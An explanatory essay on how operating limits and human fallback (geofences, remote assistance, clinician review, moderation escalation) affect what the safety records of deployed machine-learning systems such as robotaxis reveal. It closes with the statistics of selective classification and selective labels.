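# Human fallback and restricted operating domains: what the track record of deployed machine learning shows

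## How operating limits and human fallback keep a model on familiar inputs

Machine learning builds software from examples. Developers collect a large set of inputs, usually labelled with the right answers, and adjust a program (the model) until it gives good answers on that set. Such models now drive taxis without a human driver, mark suspicious areas on medical scans and remove posts from social networks. Many have good records, and many work within limits. A robotaxi company chooses the streets and weather its cars drive in. A hospital decides which scans go to the model and has a doctor check the results. A social network sends posts that its filter cannot classify to human moderators.

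Operating limits and human fallback make the records of deployed models hard to interpret. A model may do well because it copes with unfamiliar inputs, or because it rarely receives any. The difference matters for road safety, for medicine, and for a dispute in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Some alignment researchers expect that a method that makes a model behave well in training will fail once the inputs change. Whether the good record of deployed systems is evidence against this view depends on how the limits work.

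### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a model's training data and the inputs it receives in use. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a model that is trained to recognise dogs from photographs and is expected to fail on drawings of dogs, which a child would recognise easily.

The right answers have not changed in this case, since a drawn dog still counts as a dog. If x is the input and y is the right answer, then p(x), how often different inputs occur, has changed, while p(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input, has not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. They point out that the machine itself can also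 cause the change, as when a faulty camera blurs its images of a street that is exactly as before.

In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, so p(y|x) itself changes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* notes that a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccines existed would badly overestimate the risk afterwards. A scan that once indicated a poor outlook now indicates a better one. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a model that controls traffic lights from the number of cars in each lane. If the city's traffic pattern changes, the same count at the same junction can lead to a quite different queue a few minutes later.

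The two kinds of change call for different defences. A detector that compares new inputs with the training data can flag a drawing given to a model trained on photographs. After a concept shift, the inputs may look ordinary, so somebody has to compare the model's answers with what later happened to notice a problem.

### The operational design domain

Engineers who cannot make a model handle every input can restrict the conditions in which it works. In driving, these conditions are called the operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary of automated driving, defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one feature of such a system, "is specifically designed to function". These can include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the "requisite presence or absence of certain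 traffic or roadway characteristics". One example in the standard is a vehicle that may drive only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The wider term "operating domain" applies the same idea to other fields. For example, a hospital sets an operating domain when it gives its model only adult chest X-rays from one type of scanner.

The most visible part of an ODD is often the geofence, a boundary on the map that the system may not cross. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* describes an automatic parking feature that may run without a driver only on a geofenced campus. A full ODD covers more than a geofence and a rule about snow.

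Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, has collected the conditions that this picture leaves out. Koopman and Fratrik's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019) opens with Canton Avenue, unofficially the steepest street in the world, whose upper half is cobbled and where cars slide downhill in winter, sometimes backwards. The street is less than four miles from downtown Pittsburgh, so an operating area drawn as a wide circle around the city centre would include it. The paper also lists glare, electromagnetic interference, lanes that change direction by the hour, the signals local drivers use to negotiate with one another, blue stop signs, communication delays, and out-of-date maps, which may lack a new construction zone or the special rules for a hurricane evacuation. Some of the listed conditions, such as toll booths and police stops,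 are rare but still belong in the domain. Even a careful ODD therefore includes some inputs that the model has rarely processed before.

In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins starts with the vehicle's weaknesses when setting operating limits, such as cameras that work poorly in low, bright sun or brakes that need more room on ice. The developer must then show that the vehicle drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control to a driver. If the evidence of safety inside the domain falls short, the developer may have to restrict the domain further. This is sensible engineering, but it means that a good record inside the domain is partly a result of developers choosing conditions the system handles well.

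The operational design domain (ODD) never exactly matches what the model has learned, and Hodge and colleagues treat the two as separate. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD, but a rare European sign is inside it and may still be unfamiliar to the model because the training images include only a handful of examples. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that people define the domain by what people find difficult, such as fog and rain, whereas the model works on arrays of numbers and may fail on quite different inputs. Their example is an image model that labelled street art on a building as a bus, an error that no list of weather conditions would have predicted. They propose probing the model to find its real domain, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

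### Four forms of human fallback

When the limits are not enough, a person can step in. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the ISO edition of J3016, uses "fallback" only for the response to a system failure or to an exit from the ODD, and either a person or the system may carry out that response. Here, "human fallback" refers more broadly to any arrangement in which a person decides, corrects or takes over when the model is unsure, wrong or outside its domain.

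A safety driver sits in the driver's seat of a test vehicle, watches the road and the system's behaviour, and can take control at once. The January 2026 draft of *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), defines a "test driver" in roughly this way. In what SAE International calls a "Level 3" car, the user need not watch the road but must respond when the car raises an alert. A safety driver has a harder job, because they must spot the errors that matter most without an alert. The rules California adopted in April 2026 require companies to begin testing with a safety driver, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before applying to run a commercial service with ordinary cars, a company must test them for 50,000 miles in that phase and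 another 50,000 in the driverless phase that follows.

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a driverless vehicle. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over; a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, the distant person brakes and steers in real time. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the robotaxi company's remote assistance, in which an agent sees live camera feeds, which can be rewound, and a three-dimensional view of what the software has detected. The agent mostly answers questions, such as which lane an odd arrangement of cones closes, but can propose a path in harder cases. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents do not watch cars continuously, the software starts each request, and it can reject their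 advice.

Clinician sign-off requires a person to review a model's output before it affects a patient's care. For example, a model might mark a possible tumour on a scan, and a radiologist then examines the same scan and decides what goes into the report. If the radiologist reads every scan, the check does not rely on the model to flag its own uncertainty, but the radiologist must have the time and skill to notice the model's errors and be willing to disagree with it. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* asks whether clinicians are ready to recognise when a model is wrong, and calls on them to report cases where their judgment differs from the model's prediction.

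Content moderation usually relies on escalation, since there are far too many posts for people to read them all. A filter scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule. A platform might remove everything above 0.95, leave up everything below 0.3 and send the rest to moderators. Because the filter selects what moderators see, a post that breaks the rules in a new way and scores 0.1 never reaches them unless a user reports it.

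### What each safeguard does, and what sets it off

It is more useful to sort safeguards, both operating limits and human fallback, by what happens to the input or the model's answer than by the job title of the person involved. A remote assistant may both answer questions and order stops, and these actions have quite different effects on the model's record.

| What the safeguard does | In driving | In medicine | In content moderation | Usual trigger |
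|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps an input away from the model | Geofence, weather limit | Rules on which patients or scans the model receives | Filter runs only on certain languages | A fixed rule |
| Lets the model abstain | Request for remote assistance | Uncertain scan goes to a clinician | Doubtful post goes to a moderator | The model |
| Lets a person override an output | Safety driver takes the wheel | Clinician rejects a finding | Moderator reverses a removal | The person |
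| Limits the damage afterwards | Safe stop, retrieval, smaller ODD | Hospital suspends the model | Platform withdraws a faulty filter and restores posts | Any of the three |

A fixed rule works regardless of how confident the model is, but it only covers conditions that somebody thought of beforehand. People can also add boundaries during operation. Under California's new rules, an emergency official can declare an area closed, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

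A model abstains when it declines to decide a case and passes it on. Developers choose the level of uncertainty at which this happens, and a stricter setting generally reduces errors on the remaining cases but gives people more work. In driving, the AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, uses the word "triggers" for conditions that exceed the system's capabilities and can lead to a request for help. The danger is that a vehicle will not request help when it needs it. Koopman said in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls for assistance are a matter of cost, and that the safety problem would be a vehicle "driving confused without realizing it".

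An override covers part of this gap because it doesn't require a signal from the model, but someone must already be watching and notice the problem in time.

Damage limitation applies when something has gone wrong or is about to. For a vehicle, this means reaching a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. Ideally the car leaves traffic first, but the standard also allows it to stop in its current path. A robotaxi must be able to reach this condition without human help. Other measures are slower. California's regulator can now restrict a company's operating area, hours or fleet size, or require a test driver in the car again, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In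 medicine, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* calls for a mechanism to suspend a model when its performance deteriorates. During the pandemic, for example, a widely used model that warned of sepsis had to be taken out of service after the mix of patients changed.

The safeguards also differ in what records they leave. When a rule keeps an input away from the model, there is no record of it. An abstention leaves a request in a log, and an override leaves a correction if the operator records it and the regulator asks for it. California used to require test fleets to report every "disengagement", a switch out of autonomous mode because of a failure or for safety. The new rules replace that report with others, including one on cars that get stuck in a live traffic lane and one on takeovers after a system failure. A takeover by a safety driver because the software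 made a poor choice, but did not malfunction, may therefore leave less of a public record than before.

### One trip through all four

A robotaxi passenger might want to go to a house on a steep cobbled street on a wet evening. The company has never tested its cars on wet cobbles that steep and has excluded the street from its map, so the app offers a drop-off at the bottom of the hill. The model never drives up the hill, so the trip doesn't show how well it would have handled it.

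Ten minutes into the ride, the car comes to roadworks where the cones seem to close two lanes. None of the software's interpretations scores high enough to act on. The car slows and sends a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera feed and replies that only the left lane is closed. The car moves right and carries on.

The assistant happens to keep the feed open a little longer and sees a fire hose across the road ahead. The software has classified the hose, with a high score, as a painted line, so it has sent no request for help. The assistant orders the car to stop, which the California draft permits a remote assistant to do. The order comes a moment late, and the front wheels roll onto the hose.

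The remaining task is to keep a small accident from getting worse. The car backs off the hose, pulls over at the kerb and switches on its hazard lights, which puts it in a minimal risk condition. A second car collects the passenger, a roadside crew drives the first one away, and the company closes the street to the rest of its fleet until the fire engines have gone.

The company's statistics may well record this trip as several more miles without an injury. That figure would be accurate, and it matters to passengers because it reflects system robustness, which is how well the model and its deployment safeguards perform together. Model robustness is how well the model alone performs under distribution shift. On this trip, the model never encountered the hill, needed help with the cones and got the hose wrong. Most trips are much less eventful, and the safeguards may have played no part in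 many of them, but the total does not show which ones. It is therefore unclear how much we can infer about the model alone from a good record for the whole system.

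## Three readings of a good track record

Suppose that two robotaxi companies each have five bad outcomes per 100,000 trips. For both, one trip in a hundred involves a situation unlike anything in the training data, and the other trips go well. Company A's model would mishandle half of the strange situations on its own, but the company's operating limits and remote staff deal with 99 out of every 100 of them. Company B has no safeguards, and its model mishandles one strange situation in 200. Without its safeguards, Company A would have 500 bad outcomes per 100,000 trips, 100 times as many as Company B.

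People disagree about whether real deployments are more like company A or company B. On the avoidance reading, most successful systems resemble A, and their records mainly reflect how well people and restrictions keep difficult cases away from the model. On the robustness reading, the best systems have moved close to B. Many safety engineers would decline to choose. On their whole-system reading, only the model and its safeguards together can be safe or unsafe, because passengers and patients never encounter the model alone.

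### Avoidance: people and restrictions handle the hard cases

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who led a research group at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, puts the case for avoidance bluntly. Brooks, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, wrote that "just about every successful deployment of AI" relies on one of two expedients: a person somewhere in the loop, or a very low cost of failure. Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a fuller version:

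1. When people see an AI system perform a task, they immediately guess how competent it is at related tasks, and they usually guess far too high.
2. Most successful deployments have a human somewhere in the loop, perhaps the user, whose intelligence "smooths the edges".
3. Unless developers carefully box in a system, a long tail of special cases will keep turning up, and finding and fixing them takes decades. The fixes are themselves "AI-complete", which roughly means that each would need a more powerful AI than the one it is meant to repair.

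Brooks means two kinds of people. One is the user, who makes allowances for the system, often without noticing. For example, people pick out the useful results from a search engine's list, and a Roomba has a handle so its owner can lift it out of trouble. The other is a worker whom the company keeps out of sight while it tries to get the technology to work. Brooks puts the remote staff of San Francisco's robotaxis in this group and says they stepped in every couple of minutes.

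The long-tail argument contrasts chess with roads. No unknown piece can appear on a chessboard, so faster computers eventually solved chess by brute force. Roads are open to surprises such as tumbleweed, styrofoam sheets and tornadoes, which all turn up eventually, and human drivers handle them with knowledge that has nothing to do with driving. Brooks argues that a system without such knowledge needs training for each of these events.

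The argument is an inference to the best explanation. If open environments keep producing new kinds of events, and a model needs separate training for each kind, then a model driving on the roads without restrictions should fail often. Deployed systems do not fail often, so something else must be dealing with the hard events. In case after case, Brooks finds a person, a restricted setting, or mistakes that do little harm.

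The argument depends mostly on the claim that models need separate training for each kind of event. Cummings (2021) gives a reason to believe this in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a human driver infers the rest from experience, but a vision model may fail to find the edges it has learned. Engineers usually respond by collecting more examples of such cases, which Cummings likens to plugging a dyke with a finger. Cummings also describes a driverless shuttle that collided with a slowly reversing lorry. The lorry's driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would have, but the shuttle had no rule for the situation and could not reverse.

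### Amazon's checkout-free shops

One of Brooks's examples is a chain of supermarkets where customers picked up their shopping and left, and the shop charged their cards. Brooks says each customer required an hour or more of work by people in India who watched and rewatched the videos. Brooks identifies the company only as "a major online seller", but the description fits Amazon's Just Walk Out, which uses cameras and shelf sensors to determine who took what.

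The public figures are less extreme than Brooks's. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* cites a report by the news outlet The Information that in mid-2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50. More than 1,000 remote employees labelled video for training and reviewed cases where the system failed. At 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, Brooks's figure would be right only if the average review took almost an hour and a half.

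Amazon (2024) replied that reports of reviewers watching remotely were untrue. The company said its staff label shopping data to improve the models and "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". The quoted denial covers only live video, so a person could still check a recording before the receipt goes out. Dilip Kumar, one of the technology's inventors, told Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*, that a person may verify the result when the software's confidence falls below a threshold, and that people review "a very small percentage" of videos as part of producing receipts. Kumar thought that 700 in 1,000 sounded high and denied that it described receipts, but agreed that staff had labelled a large share of early transactions in the big shops. Kumar would not give the current percentage.

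Part of the dispute comes from counting together two kinds of work that none of the published figures separates. Some workers label video from past visits to produce training data, which has no effect on what the shop charged those customers. Others act as a human fallback by checking a basket the system is unsure about before the receipt goes out, so the system's accuracy that day depends partly on them.

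The shops may be better evidence for Brooks's point about restricted settings than for the one about hidden workers. In April 2024 Amazon removed Just Walk Out from its large American grocery shops, and it has since concentrated on airports, stadiums and other small outlets where people buy a few things from a limited range. An Amazon spokesman told Del Rey that planned changes to the layout and products of the large shops would have required significant retraining. Those changes were a distribution shift, and Amazon responded by moving the system elsewhere. However, it also had commercial reasons: people on a big weekly shop wanted a running total, and the cost of the system rises with floor area. When Amazon decided to close its own Go and Fresh shops in January 2026, Just Walk Out was still running in more than 360 locations owned by others (Fortune, 2026).

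### Brooks's 2026 update, and how much help is too much

Brooks has scored a set of dated predictions every January since 2018. One was that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) accepts that Waymo has had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco for some time, but does not count the prediction as wrong, because the cars still need "a lot of human help". Brooks considers the service "somewhat less" than Level 4 automation, in which no human has to take over within the stated conditions. Brooks seems to judge the cars by what the public was promised, since the SAE standard itself describes remote assistance and requires only that the car reach a safe stop unaided.

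The update describes an incident on Brooks's street, a steep hill in San Francisco. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot load that stuck out past the side of the lorry when an empty Waymo came down the hill and started to squeeze through. Three times, Brooks walked straight at the car until it backed away. It then sat still for a while, turned partway round, paused and drove off uphill. Brooks infers that it had requested help and that a remote worker had pointed it in the right direction. If so, the company's log would contain one request for assistance and no record of Brooks stopping the car three times. This is a single anecdote from somebody with a prediction at stake, but it shows how human help can go uncounted.

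Brooks does not say how much human help would disqualify a system. Brooks wrote that Cruise, a robotaxi rival to Waymo that has since closed, was not driverless because people intervened a few per cent of the time, but did not say what percentage would have been acceptable. Human drivers get help too, when they ask for directions or call a tow truck. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares Waymo's remote staff to air traffic controllers, and few people would say that a pilot cannot fly because a controller assigns the runway. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks contrasts Waymo with the warehouse robots of Robust AI, a company Brooks founded, which have no remote operators and "just work". But any worker nearby can grab one and redirect it, so by Brooks's own second law these robots have people in the loop too. In the same post, from July 2026, Brooks agreed to count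 "watered down" services with remote operators towards another prediction, about how many cities would have driverless taxis, which made that prediction easier to score but did not set a threshold.

If any help at all counts as avoidance, no evidence could refute the avoidance reading, and a fleet that asked for help once a year would be in the same class as one that asked every mile. The reading is more useful as a claim about how much a system depends on help. The relevant measure is how often help turned a wrong action into a right one. This can be much lower than the number of requests, because a cautious company may have its cars ask for confirmation of decisions they would have got right anyway, as Waymo says it did at traffic lights that had lost power. It can also be higher if bystanders provide some of the help. Brooks estimates only how often people step in, with figures ranging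 from every couple of minutes to every few miles.

### Robustness: city streets are already full of surprises

Developers, by contrast, see the geofence as limiting where a car goes but not what happens in front of it. Waymo (2026) wrote in February that its cars "regularly encounter" a long tail of "one-in-a-million events" because they drive millions of miles a week. At four million miles a week, an event that happens once in a million miles would occur about four times. Weather rules and street maps can't keep out a mattress that has fallen off a van, so if the cars crash rarely over a long enough period, they must be handling many such events acceptably.

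A second part of the case is that the software, rather than the remote assistant, makes the decision. Waymo (2024) compared remote assistance to phoning a friend and said that its software stays in control of the vehicle throughout. According to Changing Lanes, if an assistant replies that the left lane is open, the software checks that lane for obstacles, then either accepts the advice or stays put and asks again. On this account, a bad answer from a person should cause a delay rather than a crash.

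Developers also argue that the restrictions are temporary. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the company puts an improved version of the software on the road only after assessing it under its safety framework and finding no unreasonable risk. The domain grows as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 Waymo announced that it was adding nearly 250 square miles in five metropolitan areas. Its report that June, Waymo (2026), says that the environment had "changed substantially", with airport trips and a first set of results from Atlanta, while safety "remained robust". The report compares the cars with human drivers in the same places, and in Atlanta the cars had 86% fewer injury crashes. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom the company quotes, thinks that the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusion.

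However, the developer chooses the cities. If a company enters a city only when its own tests predict success there, its results will be consistent from city to city even if the model would do badly in most of the places it has not entered. Snow is one example. Brooks noted in January that, of the ten American cities where Waymo was operating or planned to open in 2026, five rarely have snow and the other five have none. Waymo says its newest sensors will let it work in extreme winter weather. It may well be right, but a record from Phoenix and Atlanta can't establish that. Developers can also tighten the limits on where their cars drive. By Brooks's account, Waymo pulled back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

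The mattress example still holds despite this objection. A developer can screen out conditions that are visible in advance and stay put, such as steep cobbles or a snowy climate, but not things that appear without notice on an ordinary street. A long record inside a geofence is therefore fairly good evidence that the system handles sudden events on familiar kinds of road, but much weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar kinds of road.

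A further problem is that the record covers a succession of models, because Waymo keeps repairing them. Waymo says that one model searches the driving logs for poor decisions, the company generates better alternatives and trains on them, and a simulator tests the result. An event that was new in March may be in the training data by June. This is good for passengers, but it is also rather like the patching that Cummings criticised, done automatically and on a huge scale.

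Whether that matters depends on how much each repair helps in other situations. If training on one flooded underpass also improves the car's response to a burst water main, the long tail shortens quickly. If each repair covers only its own case, Brooks may be right to think in decades. Waymo is counting on repairs that help more widely. Its software now includes a model that the company trained using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI, to draw on knowledge from outside driving. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a lane that is physically clear, and the model can prompt the car to take another route. This is the kind of background knowledge that Cummings found missing in 2021, but Waymo does not report how often the model gets such scenes right.

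Some people also dispute that the car decides and people merely advise. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the remote assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", even though they do not steer continuously. In the pallet story, the hard part was recognising that somebody was unloading the lorry and that it would not move downhill out of the way, rather than steering round it. If a remote worker recognised this for the car, they made the important contribution, whoever controlled the wheels. The software's ability to reject advice protects against bad suggestions, but it does not show that the software could have managed without help.

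### The whole system: a stated domain is part of the design

To a safety engineer, much of this argument may seem to miss the point, because a lift is judged with its brakes in place. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* describes automated systems along two dimensions: how much of the task the machine takes over, and how open its environment is. A driverless underground train is highly automated and runs on a closed track. A factory robot can work unsupervised inside a safety cage. In very open environments, such as public roads in general, Fraunhofer thinks only lower levels of automation are generally possible, with a person monitoring. Robotaxis fall between these cases because they have no driver on board but operate only on a limited set of streets.

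Operating domains are restricted because an open environment contains more situations that nobody has anticipated. A narrower domain makes it easier to show that the system can handle everything relevant and that the training data represent the conditions of use. The restriction is therefore a premise of the safety argument, and testing the model without it would mean testing a different product.

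Human professionals also work within limits and refer cases to others. A licence to drive a car does not cover an articulated lorry. A pilot without an instrument rating must stay out of cloud, and a family doctor refers a patient with an unusual heart rhythm to a cardiologist. We usually still credit the doctor with a good record, even though the cardiologist sees the hardest cases. Knowing when to refer is part of being a good doctor, and a health service that sent every patient to whoever was free would be worse for everybody. It therefore seems unfair to treat limits and referrals as proof that a machine is incompetent.

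The comparison is a good reply to the objection that limiting a model's domain is a kind of cheating, but it is less useful for predicting what the model will do outside that domain. A licensing body sets a doctor's limits, whereas a robotaxi company largely proposes its own, subject to the regulator. More importantly, we know a fair amount about how people behave just beyond their training. A family doctor helping a passenger in labour on a plane will be slow and nervous, but will probably avoid absurd mistakes and will know that the task is beyond their training. A model may fail in ways that no human would, without signalling any uncertainty. Some restrictions on people also exist for reasons unrelated to ability, such as insurance or protecting a profession's income, so a professional may be quite capable outside their scope.

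An aviation case from Cummings shows both the strength of the whole-system reading and its main gap. Versions of the 737 had flown for more than fifty years when Boeing put new control software into the 737 MAX. According to Cummings, people assumed that the aircraft's long history covered the software too, though it was far from ready for service. Regulators later grounded the plane. A safety engineer would say that the old record applied only to the old combination of parts, and that replacing one of them required new evidence. This is right, and it applies equally to a robotaxi company that retrains its model or reduces its remote staff.

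But on the whole-system reading, the old record no longer applies once somebody removes a safeguard, so we can't use it to forecast whether errors will double or rise a hundredfold, which is the difference between the two companies at the start. We could accept that if safeguards stayed in place, but they are expensive. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether robotaxis make a profit, so companies have a strong reason to reduce it. Remote help can also run short without anyone deciding to withdraw it, as happened during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025. Anyone deciding how many staff to cut or keep in reserve needs some idea of how the model performs without them.

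Brooks and the safety engineers disagree less about practice than their tone suggests. Brooks also wants boxes around AI systems, and he expects most of the progress with language models to come from those boxes. They disagree about how much of a system's performance inside its box is due to the model.

### Where the readings disagree

Each reading leads to different expectations, and some of them are open to testing.

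| Question | Avoidance | Robustness | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a good record show? | That safeguards keep hard inputs away | That the model copes with many unfamiliar inputs | That this combination is safe in this domain |
| How much do people contribute? | Little time, but most of the hard decisions | Useful advice that the system could often do without | Whatever the design assigns to them |
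| What happens when limits widen or checks go? | Errors rise sharply | Errors rise slightly, if at all | Nobody knows until someone tests the new combination |
| Can the model tell when it needs help? | Not reliably, especially with the strangest inputs | Mostly, which is why it asks | The developer has to show that it can |

A and B have the same record of outcomes, so that record alone cannot show which reading is right. The number of requests for help is more informative, but it measures only how often people were consulted. To find out what they contributed, a company could replay the moments when a car asked for help in a simulator, with the help withheld. If the car nearly always ends up doing what the assistant advised, or waits safely until the obstruction clears, that would be strong evidence for the robustness reading. Often driving over the hose would be strong evidence for the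 avoidance reading. Waymo already has a simulator that can reconstruct real scenes, although the accuracy of a replay depends on how well it predicts the reactions of everyone else on the road.

Widening a domain is a more public test, provided that the new area is really different and observers look at the first weeks, before the system has been retrained on the new conditions. Removing a check is a better test still, because the roads stay the same and any change in errors is easier to trace. Developers rarely do this in a way that outsiders can study, with good reason, since people on the road would be harmed if the avoidance reading turned out to be right.

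The answers to the other questions depend on whether the model asks for help when it needs to. Imagine a model that handles few strange situations well but recognises nearly all of them. In a new city it would stop and ask constantly, which would be slow and expensive but not especially dangerous, and the company would see from its logs that it had expanded too far. A model that handles more situations but does not notice the ones it gets wrong could have a better record in its original city and a worse one in the new city, with few requests for help to alert the company. Brooks's Waymo may have had something in common with each model. It seems to have asked for help, but only after trying to pass the lorry three times.

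## What a track record measures when hard cases are removed

Since the 1950s, engineers have studied systems that pass uncertain cases to a person, as a car does when it requests human help. In that decade, C. K. Chow worked on machines that read printed characters, and he worked out when such a machine should guess at a smudged letter and when it should pass the letter to a clerk.

Suppose a wrong answer does 1 unit of harm and a handover does c units, where c is less than 1. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering does 1 − p units of harm on average. The model should therefore answer when p is at least 1 − c and hand the case over otherwise. If a misread letter does 20 times as much harm as taking up a moment of the clerk's time, c is 0.05 and the model should answer only when its best answer is at least 95% likely to be right.

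Statisticians call this a reject option. According to *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), Chow's result applies when the relevant probabilities are known. A learned model only estimates them, and its estimates can be badly wrong for inputs unlike its training data.

### Coverage and selective risk

Let f be the model and g the rule that decides whether it answers. If g(x) = 1 the model answers input x, and if g(x) = 0 it abstains. Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), describe the performance of the pair with two quantities:

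coverage = P[g(X) = 1]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | g(X) = 1]

Here ℓ is the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself, and with this simple loss, selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Any case that the model hands over does not count toward selective risk.

A stricter threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk, and plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes three ways of picking a point on it. A developer can assign a penalty to each handover, as Chow did, or set a maximum risk and answer as many cases as that allows. The third way is to set the coverage needed and then minimize the risk, which a social network with a fixed number of moderators is more likely to do.

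El-Yaniv and Wiener laid the groundwork for modern work on the subject in 2010 by studying the noise-free case, in which some rule under consideration gets every input right. A model can then avoid errors by answering only when all the rules that fit its training data agree, though it may answer very little. Real data are noisier, and for deep neural networks Geifman and El-Yaniv use a labelled sample to choose a threshold that keeps selective risk below a target with high probability. Their guarantee holds only while new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample.

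A lower selective risk does not require a better model. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) tested one image model with two confidence thresholds. The version that answered only when it was at least 80% confident covered 20 percentage points fewer images than the version with a 50% threshold, and it scored 0.06 higher on the images it answered. A buyer who saw only the scores might have thought the first version used a better model.

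### Two models with almost the same record

Conversely, very different models can produce similar records. Suppose 2% of inputs lie outside a system's operating domain. Models A and B both err on 0.1% of inputs inside the domain, but outside it A errs on 2% of inputs and B on 20%. Unlike the two robotaxi companies in the earlier example, A and B have the same safeguard, a handover that catches 95% of the outside inputs and raises no false alarms.

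| Per million inputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model decides | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Errors inside the domain | 980 | 980 |
| Errors on outside inputs that the handover missed | 20 | 200 |
| **Error rate on the cases it decides** | **0.102%** | **0.120%** |
| Further errors it would make on the other 19,000 | 380 | 3,800 |
| **Error rate without safeguards** | **0.138%** | **0.498%** |

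B is ten times as bad as A on unfamiliar inputs, and without the handover it would make 3.6 times as many errors overall, but its track record looks only 18% worse.

The formula for selective risk explains the small gap. If q is the share of outside inputs, d the share of those that the handover catches, a the error rate inside the domain and b the error rate outside it, then

selective risk = [(1 − q)a + q(1 − d)b] / [(1 − q) + q(1 − d)]

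We would like to learn about b. In the record, b is multiplied by q(1 − d), which is one in a thousand, whereas without safeguards it would be multiplied by q, which is one in fifty. The handover therefore makes b's effect on the record twenty times smaller, and that effect is added to 980 ordinary errors that don't depend on b.

Collecting more cases is of limited help. An observer would need about 520,000 decided cases from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A and B at the usual 5% significance level. Without safeguards, about 3,900 from each would be enough. Even the larger sample would show only that B makes more errors, not where it makes them. If B were slightly better inside the domain, with an error rate of 0.082% instead of 0.1%, the two records would be the same.

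The example assumes that the outside inputs the handover misses are no harder than the ones it catches. The missed cases may be harder than average, because a model that is confidently wrong gives no reason for a handover. The record would then contain more errors, but we would still learn little from them about the 19,000 cases that went to people.

### Nobody sees what the model would have done

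The quickest way to tell A from B would be to look at the handed-over cases, where A would get about 2 in 100 wrong and B about 20. But once a person has taken over, there is often no answer from the model to check, or no way to find out whether its answer would have worked.

Researchers call a version of this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering it as a graduate student while advising a company that made very small loans. Loan officers decided who got a loan, and the company recorded who paid it back. The repayment data could show whether a model was right to refuse someone the officers had approved, but not whether it was right to approve someone they had refused, because that person never received a loan.

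Let Y be the outcome, X the recorded facts about the applicant, and D = 1 a decision that lets us see the outcome. We want P(Y | X), but a model that learns from the observed outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out. The two differ if the officers refused people for good reasons that were not recorded, such as an evasive answer at the interview.

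Without further assumptions, the best available answer is a range. Suppose a model would approve 600 applicants, and that officers approved 500 of them, of whom 25 defaulted. The model's default rate would be about 4% if none of the other 100 would have defaulted, and about 21% if all of them would have. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the range widens with the number of people whom the model would accept but the humans turned away. The range is therefore wider for a model that often departs from the humans' decisions, which is where it might do the most good or harm.

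*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single figure instead of a range by adding two assumptions. The first is that the recorded facts account for any link between the human's choice and the outcome. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. Deployment safeguards tend to break the second assumption on purpose. For example, a geofence keeps the system off certain streets, so the data include no cases from them.

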